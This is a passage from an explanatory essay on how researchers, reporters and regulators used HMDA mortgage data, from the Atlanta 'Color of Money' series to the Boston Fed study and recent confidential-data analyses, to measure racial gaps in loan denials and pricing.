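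One of the letters included figures that regulators had never released before. At Atlanta's 36 savings associations, the rejection rate for Black applicants had been 1.8 to 3.7 times the rate for white applicants in every year from 1981 to 1987. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised these lenders, could have worked this out years earlier from records it already held.

Lenders responded faster than their regulators, and within about four months of the series, nine of them had set up loan pools worth $72 million. Southern Exposure's *The Color of Money* (1988) lists the articles as one impetus for Georgia's first county-sponsored fair-housing ordinance. But *"The Color of Money" revisited* (Wyly and Holloway, 1999) repeated the analysis with HMDA data for 1992 to 1996 and found only a slight improvement in lending, with a ratio of 4.2 to 1.

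### From tract totals to a settlement

The Justice Department had been waiting for the agencies' letters before deciding whether to subpoena loan files. It later asked dozens of Atlanta lenders for information, then focused on one, Decatur Federal Savings and Loan.

The tract totals had shown where Decatur Federal lent, and investigators now looked for the reasons. In the redlining part of the case, they found that it had drawn its official service area in a way that left out much of the local Black population, had placed almost all its branches in white areas, and had done little to advertise to Black customers. They also obtained several thousand loan applications and found that race helped to predict who was refused, even when they compared Black and white applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit records.

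Decatur Federal denied discriminating, but in September 1992 it agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants it had turned down and to seek business in the neighbourhoods it had neglected. The case was the Justice Department's first against a lender's whole pattern of marketing and underwriting.

HMDA data gave a reporter, and then the government, a reason to look at Atlanta. Nobody could have compiled the list of 48 people from the public data, which did not yet include refusals. The process was also slow, with the settlement coming more than four years after the series and eleven years after the earliest loans it covered.

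### The first national denial rates

In January 1989 Dedman extended his work to the whole country, using government records of 10 million applications to savings associations. In an article excerpted in RealClearInvestigations' *Investigative Classics the Color of Money Red Lines Separate Blacks and Whites* (2018), he reported that these lenders rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as white ones. Congress expanded HMDA to cover applications later that year.

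The first figures under the new rules covered 1990 and included banks and many mortgage companies as well as savings associations. Lenders denied conventional home-purchase loans, those without government insurance, to about 34 percent of Black applicants, 21 percent of Hispanic applicants, 14 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of Asian applicants. Neither chance nor one city's history could explain a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white applicants across the national market.

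The national figures showed that the gap was large and widespread, but not what caused it. Credit history, which the register did not record, could still explain it, as lenders pointed out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston set out to test that explanation by collecting the missing information from lenders in its area.

### Loan prices and the subprime boom

Denial rates do not measure the harm that loans do to the people who get them. HMDA began to cover prices only in 2004, as the subprime market neared its peak. A lender had to report the price of a first mortgage if its annual percentage rate was at least 3 percentage points above the yield on US Treasury securities of the same maturity, or at least 5 points above for a second mortgage. The Federal Reserve called these loans "higher-priced".

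Three of its staff, Avery, Canner and Cook, published the first analysis, *New Information Reported under HMDA and Its Application in Fair Lending*, in 2005. They found that 32.4 percent of Black borrowers with conventional first mortgages for home purchase had a higher-priced loan, compared with 8.7 percent of non-Hispanic white borrowers. They then adjusted for the borrower information in the register, mainly income, loan amount, metropolitan area and whether there was a co-applicant. In a further step, they compared only borrowers who used the same lender, while keeping those adjustments.

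| Black–white gap in 2004, conventional first mortgages | Denials, home purchase | Higher-priced loans, home purchase | Higher-priced loans, refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 13.8 points | 23.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Adjusted for borrower's recorded details | 11.4 points | 18.0 points | 16.6 points |
| Adjusted for those details and lender | 7.3 points | 7.0 points | 4.7 points |

Avery and his co-authors concluded that borrowers' recorded characteristics and their choice of lender explained more than two-thirds of the raw gap in prices. Choice of lender accounted for most of that, because Black borrowers were much more likely to use lenders that charged everybody high prices. This might be harmless if people with weak credit were going to the firms that would serve them. But brokers may have been steering Black customers with good credit to expensive lenders, or cheaper lenders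 may have stayed out of their neighbourhoods. The researchers raise all these possibilities and say the data are not enough to distinguish between them. Adjusting for the lender removes the effect of steering from the gap, much as adjusting for diplomas would have hidden the harm in *Griggs*.

Eight subprime lenders gave a research centre at Georgetown University data from outside HMDA, including their borrowers' credit scores. Among these lenders' home-purchase customers, the Black–white gap in higher-priced loans was only 1.5 points after the researchers adjusted for HMDA's fields, and it fell by about a third when they added the credit information. For refinancing, adding that information eliminated a gap of 1.2 points. At least at these eight firms, a customer's race made little difference to whether a loan was higher-priced, but this finding does not explain how borrowers came to these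 lenders.

Readers with different prior views interpreted such figures differently. Inman's *Mortgage data links higher priced loans delinquencies* (2007) notes that several outside groups gave more weight to discrimination than the Federal Reserve did. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, stressed that recorded differences explained only about half of the disparity in the 2007 data. Neither side could settle the argument without information missing from the file.

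In the next year's release, the higher-priced share of reported loans rose from 15.5 percent for 2004 to 26.2 percent for 2005, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher Priced Lending Increased Significantly in ’05, Fed Reports* (2006). Yet an industry estimate of the subprime share of new lending rose only from about 19 percent to 20 percent. *Higher-Priced Home Lending and the 2005 HMDA Data*, by Avery, Brevoort and Canner, attributes much of the difference to how the threshold for classifying a loan as higher-priced worked.

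Lenders usually base mortgage rates on how long they expect a loan to last, often only a few years, but the reporting rule compared the loan with Treasury securities of its full term. Suppose a lender charges 4 points more than the five-year Treasury yield for a 30-year mortgage. If five-year securities yield 3.4 percent and 30-year securities yield 5 percent, the mortgage rate is 7.4 percent. That is 2.4 points above the 30-year yield, so the lender does not report the price. If the two yields are 4.3 and 4.6 percent a year later, the same borrower would pay 8.3 percent on a new loan. That is 3.7 points above the 30-year yield, so the loan counts as higher-priced even though its risk and the lender's margin have not changed. Short-term and long-term rates converged in 2005, and many loans were newly classified as higher-priced for this reason.

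The rule distorted the 2004 figures in the opposite direction. Adjustable-rate loans were then much more likely to stay below the line than fixed-rate loans of similar risk, because their initial rates were lower. By the end of 2005, the two were about equally likely to exceed it. In 2004, the San Francisco area had the lowest share of higher-priced loans of any metropolitan area, at 2 percent, compared with 42 percent in McAllen, Texas. Borrowers in the West used adjustable-rate loans more than borrowers elsewhere, so the rule probably accounts for part of San Francisco's low figure.

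The register also omitted the terms that made many of these loans dangerous. It did not show whether the rate could change, when a low introductory rate would end, whether the borrower would owe a penalty for repaying early, whether the payments covered only interest, or whether anyone had checked the borrower's stated income. It also left out the borrower's total debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A typical subprime loan at the time had a fixed rate for two years and then a much higher adjustable rate, and a borrower who could not refinance in time might be unable to pay. In the public file, this loan could look the same as a fixed-rate mortgage with a somewhat high rate. Lenders did not report most of these terms until later, starting with their 2018 data.

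The data also arrived too late. The full national file for 2005 came out in September 2006, when a loan made in January 2005 was already twenty months old. The 2006 figures followed in September 2007, after New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, had filed for bankruptcy that April. *The 2006 HMDA data* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2007) used those figures to study how higher-priced lending and credit scores in each county were related to serious delinquency, but borrowers were already falling behind by then.

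Lenders file their registers the year after they make their decisions, and some that collapsed in 2007 never filed for that year. The share of loans that were higher-priced fell from 28.7 percent in 2006 to 18.3 percent in 2007, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *Subprime Implosion Detailed In 2007 HMDA Data* warns that the absence of these lenders may have exaggerated the decline. The records also omit some of the lending that most needed study, from the last months before these firms collapsed. If the firms had filed quarterly, at least the earlier part of that lending would have been on record.

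The price data accurately showed who was receiving expensive credit and from whom. Fewer than 500 lenders made 96 percent of the higher-priced loans in 2004, and ten of them made 38 percent. A regulator worried about the market would have known which lenders to examine first. The Federal Reserve's staff, however, wrote about the data mainly as evidence on fairness. They correctly warned that the data alone could not show whether lending was fair, and they also warned that unfounded accusations might discourage firms from serving people with weak credit. In hindsight, the greater danger was too much lending to these borrowers, which an analysis of racial gaps was not designed to detect.

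A later case shows what investigators could find when they had more than the public file. In 2011 Countrywide, once the largest US mortgage lender, agreed to pay $335 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had charged over 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers more than similar white borrowers and had steered over 10,000 of them into subprime loans. The case began with referrals from bank regulators.

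### How examiners choose lenders and files

Avery, Canner and Cook's article on the 2004 data describes a Federal Reserve screening program that compares similar applicants instead of relying on raw gaps between groups. For each lender and type of loan, the program matches Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants who applied in the same area at about the same time, with similar incomes and loan amounts, and tests whether the matched groups had different results. It uses the exact application dates, which the public file omits, and gives examiners a list of matched files to pull when they visit the lender.

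The three ran a simplified version on all 8,853 lenders that reported for 2004. They could make at least one match for 13,260 combinations of a lender and a loan type, but only 2,418 of these had at least 50 borrowers in each group. The share of the combinations with a statistically significant gap in denial rates fell from 23 percent before matching to 11 percent after.

Chance alone does not explain the gaps. The screen flagged 11 percent of the combinations at the 10 percent significance level, about as many as chance could produce, but almost all of those gaps went against minorities, and chance would have split them evenly. The screen still flagged 6 percent of the combinations at the stricter 1 percent level. The cause could have been credit history as easily as discrimination.

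The next steps depend on material that only an examiner can demand. Examiners first obtain the lender's underwriting policies and the missing facts about each loan, such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. If these explain the whole difference in prices, examiners normally close the inquiry. If a gap remains, they ask the lender to justify it. Many such lenders let loan officers adjust prices at their discretion, and tell examiners that the officers were matching a competitor's offer or that some customers bargained harder. Examiners then expect proof, such as notes made in the loan file at the time. They may also read individual files and interview staff and customers before deciding whether to take action.

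After the 2004 data arrived, the Federal Reserve contacted the lenders under its supervision with relatively large price gaps. About 2 percent of reporting lenders had a significant difference in the incidence of higher-priced loans after matching, so the screen narrowed several thousand institutions to fewer than 200. Fields added to the register in 2018 made this first step more precise. The US Government Accountability Office's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021) reports that regulators use these fields to identify possible discrimination and to decide which examinations to do first.

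### The Markup's analysis and the industry's reply

Those new fields also let outsiders address part of a long-standing objection from lenders, who had answered every study of the public file by pointing out that it omitted the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the credit score. The public file for 2018 contained the first two. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, used the 2019 file to test whether accounting for those two ratios would eliminate the racial gap.

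The reporters started with more than 17 million applications and kept 2.4 million, all of which were for conventional first mortgages on homes the buyers meant to live in and ended in a loan or a denial. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how race was related to denial while holding 16 other variables constant. These included income, age, loan amount, property value, both new ratios, the type of lender and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

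According to Martinez, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied as comparable white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These are ratios of odds, which somewhat overstate the difference in probabilities. For instance, if lenders deny 10 percent of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies a denial rate of about 17 percent for Black applicants, or 1.7 times as high. The distinction matters more for large ratios. The article also reports that applicants with the worst debt ratios were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ones, which could be a ratio of probabilities only if lenders denied almost no one in the healthy group.

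A simpler comparison, without a regression, also showed a racial disparity. In three of the four debt-to-income bands, lenders approved a larger share of white applicants earning less than $100,000 than of Black applicants earning $100,000 or more.

The analysis was much less informative about particular places and firms. The reporters ran their model on 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, but 709 had too few applications to give meaningful results. They found 89 areas where the odds of denial for at least one group were at least 50 percent higher than for white applicants. Of the more than 5,500 lenders that filed, only 72 had the 5,000 applications the reporters required for a separate test, so a small lender could discriminate for years without appearing in a study of this kind. The test produced statistically significant results for 26 of the 72. The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage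 Lenders Showed Significant Disparities Here Are the Worst* (2021) singles out seven that were at least twice as likely to deny applicants of colour.

The industry replied that the data still lacked one of the three missing facts. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators themselves had made clear that denial gaps in HMDA data cannot be used on their own to assess fair lending. It also objected that the reporters had left out government-insured loans, which serve many people with low credit scores and small down payments.

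The objection about credit scores is serious. Among applicants for conventional loans of standard size, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and about 35 points higher for white applicants, so scores must account for some of the gap. They may not account for all of it. Martinez cites an analysis by the CFPB, which has access to the scores, that found higher denial rates for people of colour even with scores held constant. The objection about excluding government-insured loans is weaker, because including them would have narrowed the raw gap without closing it. Black applicants obtained about 65 percent of the government-insured loans they sought and 61 percent of the conventional ones, while white applicants obtained about 75 percent of each.

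Two of the seven lenders said their own analyses contradicted the findings. Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation reported no significant gap after it controlled for credit and loan characteristics. Movement Mortgage also cited internal analysis but gave no details. Outsiders could not check either claim because the scores are confidential.

The reporters had established that the gap remained after accounting for debts and down payments, the two explanations that had become testable. They had not shown that any of the seven lenders broke the law. Some of the responses went further than this evidence. The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage-Lending Industry After Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that the Justice Department, the CFPB and a bank regulator cited the findings when they launched an initiative against redlining that October. After the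 reporters contacted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the quasi-governmental companies that buy about half of US mortgages, both announced that their underwriting software would start to count on-time rent payments. Minnesota's attorney general warned lenders to expect investigations if they did not review their criteria.

Such attention had been scarce in the preceding decade. Referrals of redlining cases to the Justice Department fell from about 25 in 2010 to fewer than 10 in 2019, even though lenders filed their registers every year and included much more detail from 2018.

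## What studies using lenders' confidential files changed

Application records released in October 1991 showed that lenders in Boston had turned down about 30 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11 percent of white applicants. High-income minority applicants were turned down more often than low-income white ones. Lenders blamed the gap on credit histories, debts and down payments, which the records did not include.

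Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (the Boston Fed) collected the missing facts. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) describes how they wrote to the 131 lenders in the area that had received at least 25 applications in 1990. They asked about all 1,143 of these lenders' Black and Hispanic applicants and a random sample of 3,300 white ones. Each lender received its own HMDA register with 38 columns added for details such as debts, savings, late payments, employment and the home's appraised value. The lenders' staff filled these in from the loan files, which the researchers never saw.

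After exclusions for closed banks, lost files and missing answers, the final sample had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black or Hispanic applicants. The sixteen lenders that tracked their costs spent about an hour and $30 on each loan, which would put the whole survey at about $135,000. The survey also revealed mistakes in the original filings. One suburban bank discovered that 51 applicants it had reported as Hispanic were white.

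Lenders had denied 28.1 percent of the minority applicants in the sample and 10.3 percent of the white ones, a raw gap of nearly 18 points. Part of the gap arose, as lenders had argued, because minority applicants had less wealth, smaller down payments and worse credit records. But lenders would have denied only about 20 percent of white applicants with those same characteristics, according to the model's estimates, leaving an adjusted gap of about 8 points. The Boston Fed (2020) uses these figures in its summary of the study, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1996. The 1992 paper gave more prominence to a smaller gap from the same model, between an estimated denial rate of 17 percent for minority applicants with the white applicants' characteristics and 11 percent for the white applicants themselves. This gap was smaller because more of the white applicants had strong files,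 and race made less difference for applicants with strong files.

Ninety-seven percent of minority applicants with spotless records got their loans, but fewer than one in five applicants of any race had one. Lenders could excuse a high debt ratio if the applicant had good savings, or a late payment if there was a convincing letter, and they seemed more willing to do this for white applicants.

Examiners who inspect loan files one at a time can miss discrimination because nearly every refused applicant has some flaw that would justify the refusal. In Boston, the refused minority applicants also had weaker files on average than the refused white applicants. Munnell and colleagues concluded that examiners using the methods of the day would find only flagrant abuses, and that detecting a consistent bias would require pooling many applications. Most lenders had too few minority applicants to reveal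 such a bias.

### The argument over the Boston data

The study drew fierce criticism, and in 1995 Browne and Tootell, who had co-written it, published a long reply. One popular objection was that foreclosure rates were similar in white and minority neighbourhoods, so lenders could not have been holding minority applicants to a higher standard. This is the outcome test, and its usual weakness is that average default rates are a poor guide to how marginal borrowers perform. The foreclosure figures were also a poor measure of minority borrowers' defaults, since more than half of the minority applicants in the study were buying in mostly white areas.

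Other critics changed the model or the data. The table converts the results Browne and Tootell report into odds ratios, where 1.0 would mean race made no difference.

| Version of the analysis | Odds of denial, minority against comparable white applicants |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 |
| Without extreme values | 1.9 |
| With one critic's corrections to the data | 1.7 |
| Adding whether the lender had unverifiable information | 1.8 |
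| Adding whether credit history met the lender's guidelines | 1.6 |
| Single-family homes only | 2.4 |
| Buildings with two to four homes only | 1.1 (not significant) |

Correcting the data made little difference. The result for two- to four-family buildings, which looks more damaging, comes from only 393 applications, and Browne and Tootell found no statistical basis for analysing property types separately.

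The disagreement about credit guidelines is harder to settle. The survey had asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines, and critics added the answer to the model as a control. This control may capture problems in a file that a few standard questions miss, but it may also remove part of the discrimination that the study was trying to measure, because the lenders answered after making their decisions. They recorded some refused applicants who had almost no credit problems as failing the guidelines, and their answers varied with race and with the size of the down payment, which has nothing to do with credit history. Even with this control, the odds ratio was still 1.6 and statistically significant.

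Other critics objected that the model treated the down payment as fixed, although an applicant who heard that the bank was about to refuse might offer more money. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers could do this, because recent home buyers had median liquid savings of only $1,036. When the two researchers replaced the recorded loan-to-value ratio with one predicted from other facts about the applicant, the estimated effect of race grew.

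*An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study* (Glennon and Stengel 1994) was written by economists at a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They found numerous data errors and agreed with much of the criticism of the Boston model. For example, it gave the same weight to a rise in the loan-to-value ratio from 50 to 55 percent as to one from 90 to 95 percent, although lenders worry mainly about high ratios. Their own model used thresholds for debts and down payments, and also included education and time in an occupation. It correctly predicted 52 percent of denials in a sample of 1,367 applications, compared with 41 percent for the Boston model. Being Black or Hispanic raised the average probability of denial by 49 percent in the new model and 56 percent in the Boston model. Glennon and Stengel called their conclusion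 a "qualified confirmation".

They also attributed 56 percent of the raw gap to applicants' characteristics and 44 percent to different treatment. They believed that the Boston study had attributed 56 percent to different treatment, but the Boston figures seem to give the same 44 percent, because the adjusted gap of 7.9 points is 44 percent of the raw gap of 17.8.

Harrison (1998), in a reconsideration also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, argued that the original study used invalid statistical methods and that its data contained no significant evidence of discrimination. A later reanalysis in the US housing department's *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America* found large differences that the critics' objections could not explain. On balance, the reanalyses support a real effect of race in Boston in 1990, though its estimated size depends on how far one trusts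 the lenders' judgements of their applicants.

### Nine million applications and a race-blind recommendation

The Boston survey covered one city and one year, and it depended on lenders' cooperation. The fields lenders began to report in 2018 gave regulators' economists similar information for most of the country every year. In a 2025 *Journal of Finance* study, Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of this data to repeat the Boston comparison.

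They started with nearly 15 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that lenders had decided. They kept nearly 9 million, all for 30-year fixed-rate loans of ordinary size that had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems. One system belongs to Fannie Mae, one to Freddie Mac and one to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government insurer of home loans. The systems estimate the risk of default and check the loan against each programme's rules. They may not use race or a stand-in for it such as neighbourhood. The lender can overrule them, and a human underwriter makes the final decision.

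Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. Bhutta and colleagues adjusted this gap in two steps.

| Denial gap with white applicants | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Adjusted for the automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also adjusted for credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, income, loan amount, county, month and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

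For Asian applicants, the gap after all adjustments was 1.4 points. The researchers call these remaining gaps "excess denials".

The automated recommendations alone would have produced a gap in denial rates of about 9 percentage points between Black and white applicants, about the same as the gap in lenders' actual decisions. A system that receives no data on race can still refuse Black applicants at a much higher rate when their credit scores are 40 points lower on average. Adjusting for the recommendation removed only about half of the lenders' gap, because lenders often refused people the software had approved and sometimes did the reverse. Excess denials occurred both among applicants the software had approved and among those it had not.

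The newer fields accounted for most of the gap that Bhutta and colleagues could explain. Using only the facts that lenders had reported before 2018, they could explain little of it. Lenders had been right for decades that the register lacked the most important facts. The Markup's analysis of public data for 2019, which included the two ratios but no credit scores, gave an odds ratio of 1.8 for Black applicants. The excess denials of 2 points in Bhutta and colleagues' study, on top of a 16 percent denial rate, imply an odds ratio of only about 1.15, although the two studies covered different kinds of loan.

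Other government economists have found similar gaps in the confidential data, except for FHA purchase loans. Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, studied applications from 2020. For conventional purchase loans, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants fell from 7.8 percentage points to 1.9 after he adjusted for credit factors and other details. For FHA purchase loans, it fell only from 6.7 to 4.4. Popick suggests that credit factors explain less of the FHA gap because Black and white FHA applicants have more similar finances. That would explain the small reduction, but not why lenders denied Black FHA applicants so much more often. Bhutta and colleagues, who adjusted for each lender and for the automated recommendation, found excess denials of roughly the same size in every loan programme.

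They attribute the fall from 8 points in Boston to 2 points nationally to better compliance with fair lending law. However, their comparison leaves out loans that never went through one of the three systems, and it compares applicants only with others at the same lender. If Black borrowers are more likely to apply to lenders that reject many applicants, the adjusted gap does not include the effect of that choice.

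### Are the last two points discrimination?

Bhutta and colleagues think that even 2 points overstates disparate treatment. Their first reason is that the automated systems use some facts that HMDA omits, such as savings. Among applicants with the same HMDA data, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white ones. Since the software ignores race, Black applicants must have looked somewhat riskier on the facts HMDA omits. The software showed no such gap for Hispanic or Asian applicants, so any hidden risk behind their excess denials would have to come from facts the software doesn't use either.

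The second reason comes from comparing lenders. Suppose one lender ignores savings, and another refuses half of the applicants who would have less than three months' mortgage payments left in the bank. Among applicants with similar recorded facts, 4 percent of white applicants and 8 percent of Black applicants would have that little left. The second lender will therefore refuse an extra 2 percent of white applicants and an extra 4 percent of Black applicants, and will show excess denials of 2 percentage points even though it applies the same rule to everybody. The first lender will show none. If hidden differences like this cause excess denials, lenders that are stricter with white applicants should also have larger excess denials of minority applicants.

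Bhutta and colleagues tested this on the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants compared with the market average, given the same recorded facts. Stricter lenders tended to have more excess denials, with a correlation of 0.5 for Hispanic applicants and about 0.65 for both Black and Asian applicants. The least strict lenders had excess denials close to zero.

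The test relies on two assumptions. The first is that a lender looks strict because of its policies, not because riskier people apply to it. The researchers checked this using the automated recommendations and found that applicants to strict lenders were no riskier than others. The second is that a lender that is strict with typical white applicants is also strict with people whose finances resemble those of a typical refused Black applicant. When the researchers measured strictness again among applicants with lower incomes and credit scores, the ranking of lenders hardly changed. Strict standards also seemed to reduce missed payments. Among 48 lenders whose government-backed loans the researchers could follow, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, even after adjusting for credit scores and the two ratios.

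This is good evidence that hidden risk explains some of the excess denials, which is all that Bhutta and colleagues claim. It is weaker evidence against discrimination. Strict lenders refuse more doubtful cases, so they have more room to discriminate than lenders that approve nearly everyone. If loan staff decided those cases against Black applicants slightly more often, excess denials would also rise with strictness. Munnell and colleagues thought something close to this was happening in Boston. The repayment data cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers could not match the data to individual applicants, and so could not compare borrowers by race.

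They looked for discrimination in other ways and found no clear sign of it. Excess denials were no lower at online lenders, where staff never meet the applicant, and no higher in counties where a few lenders dominate. They were somewhat higher in places where people make more racially charged internet searches, but the race-blind software showed the same pattern. Lenders did not appear, on the whole, to discourage minority customers from applying, though survey answers indicated that minority borrowers got worse service.

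Lewis-Faupel and Tenev are less confident that hidden risk explains the remaining approval gaps. In their sensitivity analysis, an omitted factor as closely tied to race and to lenders' decisions as the credit score could not explain them. Savings or paperwork would have to matter more than credit scores do, or several smaller factors would have to add up. They treat the remaining gaps as an upper limit on what discrimination contributes across the whole market, without attributing the gaps to discrimination.

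### The end of the month

The strongest challenge to Bhutta and colleagues once came from three economists who studied the timing of loan approvals. Many loan officers have monthly targets. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Loan Officers Discriminate?* compares them with police officers who, under a monthly quota, may ticket more drivers as the month ends. The economists reasoned that loan officers who need more loans by the end of the month can't turn away good customers, so the part of the racial gap in approvals that disappears in the last week must come from the officers' discretion and not from the applicants. They attributed at least half of a 7-point gap to disparate treatment. Bhutta and colleagues objected that the 7-point gap was not adjusted for credit score, debt ratio or loan-to-value ratio.

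That estimate is now out of date. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu have replaced their earlier paper with *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (2026), which estimates the unexplained gap for Black applicants at 2.4 percentage points at the start of the month and about zero at the end. An applicant would need a credit score about 25 points higher to raise their chances by 2.4 percentage points. The two teams now roughly agree on the size of the unexplained gap and disagree mostly about its cause.

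Applications arrive evenly through the month, but lenders complete about half of all loans in the final week. Giacoletti and colleagues found that recorded credit quality and automated recommendations do not explain why the gap closes. It closes more, by 3 to 3.3 points, for officers who have recently made few loans and at firms where weak performers leave quickly. Black borrowers who got their loans in the last week were also relatively less likely to default. Hidden risk seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because that risk would have to disappear every month and return a few days later.

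The weak point is that HMDA records when a loan closes, which is later than when the lender approves it. If a lender approves an application on the 20th and the buyer closes on the 30th to save on interest, the loan will look like an end-of-month approval. If Black borrowers put off closing more than others, the gap would narrow at the end of the month without any change in how officers behave.

Giacoletti and colleagues answer that Black borrowers are no more sensitive than others to the interest saved, and that the gap also narrows for refinancing, where borrowers aren't waiting for a lease to end. After making a generous allowance for unmeasured factors, they estimate that at least 1.3 of the 2.4 points come from the lender's side. When they restrict the sample to financially comfortable borrowers, the estimate is at least 1.8. But they also report that Black applicants face more delays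 and are more likely to be an officer's last loan of the month. Delays unrelated to the officer's effort would push the figures in the same direction.

They favour the explanation that Black applicants' files need more work, such as correcting a credit report or refiling documents, and that officers do this work when they need more loans. Consistent with this, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often gave "incomplete application" or problems with verification as the reason for excess denials, especially of Hispanic and Asian applicants. Their main estimate excludes applications that borrowers withdrew or never finished, so it does not capture any cases where officers' neglect led to those outcomes.

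Neither study can show whether this is disparate treatment. An officer who follows up on a missing payslip for a white applicant but not for a Black one is discriminating, whereas neglecting every difficult file equally is a neutral practice with unequal results. Records of contact between officers and applicants would distinguish the two, but HMDA data doesn't include any.

### Interest rates and upfront points

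Researchers can better control for credit risk when comparing interest rates by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies guarantee lenders against default for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio. If two borrowers match on both, the lender faces the same cost of credit risk, so any difference in their interest rates must come from how the lender chose to price the loans.

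Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace used this fact to compare borrowers. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a summary of their working paper, reports that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $200,000 loan come to about $158 in the first year. The researchers estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year. Lenders that relied on algorithms also charged minority borrowers 5.3 basis points more on purchase loans. One possible reason is that these lenders, like others, charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, which software can do without data on race.

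Their definition of discrimination is wider than the one Bhutta and colleagues use, and includes any practice that costs minority borrowers more and that the lender cannot justify by credit risk. Charging more to people who do not compare offers would count, even if the lender did the same to white borrowers. A large gap under this definition is therefore consistent with a small gap under the narrower one.

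The main reply concerns discount points, which are upfront fees that borrowers pay for a lower interest rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a choice between 6 percent with no fee and 5.75 percent with a $2,000 fee. If 30 percent of white borrowers and 20 percent of Black borrowers pay the fee, Black borrowers' average rate will be 2.5 basis points higher, though the lender made everyone the same offer. In this example, a gap of 7.9 basis points would require a difference of about 32 percentage points in how often the two groups paid the fee.

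According to Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, Bhutta and Hizmo used data on FHA loans to argue that borrowers' choices between rates and fees may account for the apparent gaps in price. Zhang and Willen replied that these choices cannot account for all of the gaps, and that lenders offer minority borrowers worse combinations of rates and fees. Neither the public nor the confidential HMDA data can settle this disagreement, because both show only the combination a borrower accepted, not the others the lender offered.

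Later studies included the fees, but their estimates of the gap still differed. Using data for 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid 1 basis point more than similar white borrowers and Hispanic borrowers paid 2 basis points more, with extra fees of $40 and $80 respectively on a $200,000 loan. Popick estimated rates, points, lender credits and fees together for 2020. He found that Black borrowers with conventional purchase loans paid 6.1 basis points more and Hispanic borrowers paid 6.4 more. With fees included, he put the extra cost on a $200,000 loan at $1,583 and $1,725 respectively. Those totals are for borrowers who keep the loan for its full 30 years. Few do, so the totals exaggerate the usual cost. For FHA loans, the extra cost was $541 for Black borrowers and $26 for Hispanic borrowers.

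### What the public totals had got right

The confidential files confirmed that lenders refused Black applicants far more often than white ones, as reporters and community groups had concluded from the public figures. The public figures could not show how much of the raw gap each cause explained, or whether those shares were changing. In 1990, the national denial rate for conventional home-purchase loans was 2.4 times as high for Black applicants as for white ones, and in the 2018 and 2019 applications the ratio was still above 2. If discrimination by lenders fell as much as Bhutta and colleagues believe, the public would hardly have noticed from the denial rates.

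The market average also hides large gaps at some lenders. At least ten of the 100 largest had excess denial rates of 4 percentage points or more for Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants. A regulator with the confidential register can identify these lenders, although Popick notes that even the confidential data are not enough to establish that a lender broke the law.

Disparate impact can also be large when the adjusted gap is small, because adjusting for credit scores can hide harm caused by relying on those scores, just as adjusting for diplomas could in *Griggs*. Credit scores usually leave out rent payments, and in 2018 and 2019 Fannie Mae's software left them out too, which put reliable tenants with little other credit history at a disadvantage. Minority applicants are more likely to rent. If paying rent on time predicts paying a mortgage, the software underrated some of these applicants,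 and comparing applicants with the same score could not have revealed it. Fannie Mae's 2021 decision to count rent payments therefore addressed a part of the gap that was excluded from these studies' adjusted results.

Lenders' extra requirements raise a similar problem. Stricter lenders have fewer late payers, which is a business justification. But Bhutta and colleagues say the extra strictness may not be entirely justified, because the government bears most of the credit risk on most of these loans.

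Even people who want to keep disparate impact claims tend to quote the adjusted figure. NCRC cited a gap of 2.9 points between Black and white applicants, after controlling for credit score and the two ratios, in its comment opposing the CFPB's plan to drop such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That figure is a poor measure of the harm these claims address, because it excludes any harm that works through those controls. An agency that pursues only intentional discrimination would look mainly at the 2 or 3 points that remain after the controls. Under the Fair Housing Act, a court could still ask whether the lending rules behind the other 6 or 7 points are necessary.

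## Experiments with matched applicants

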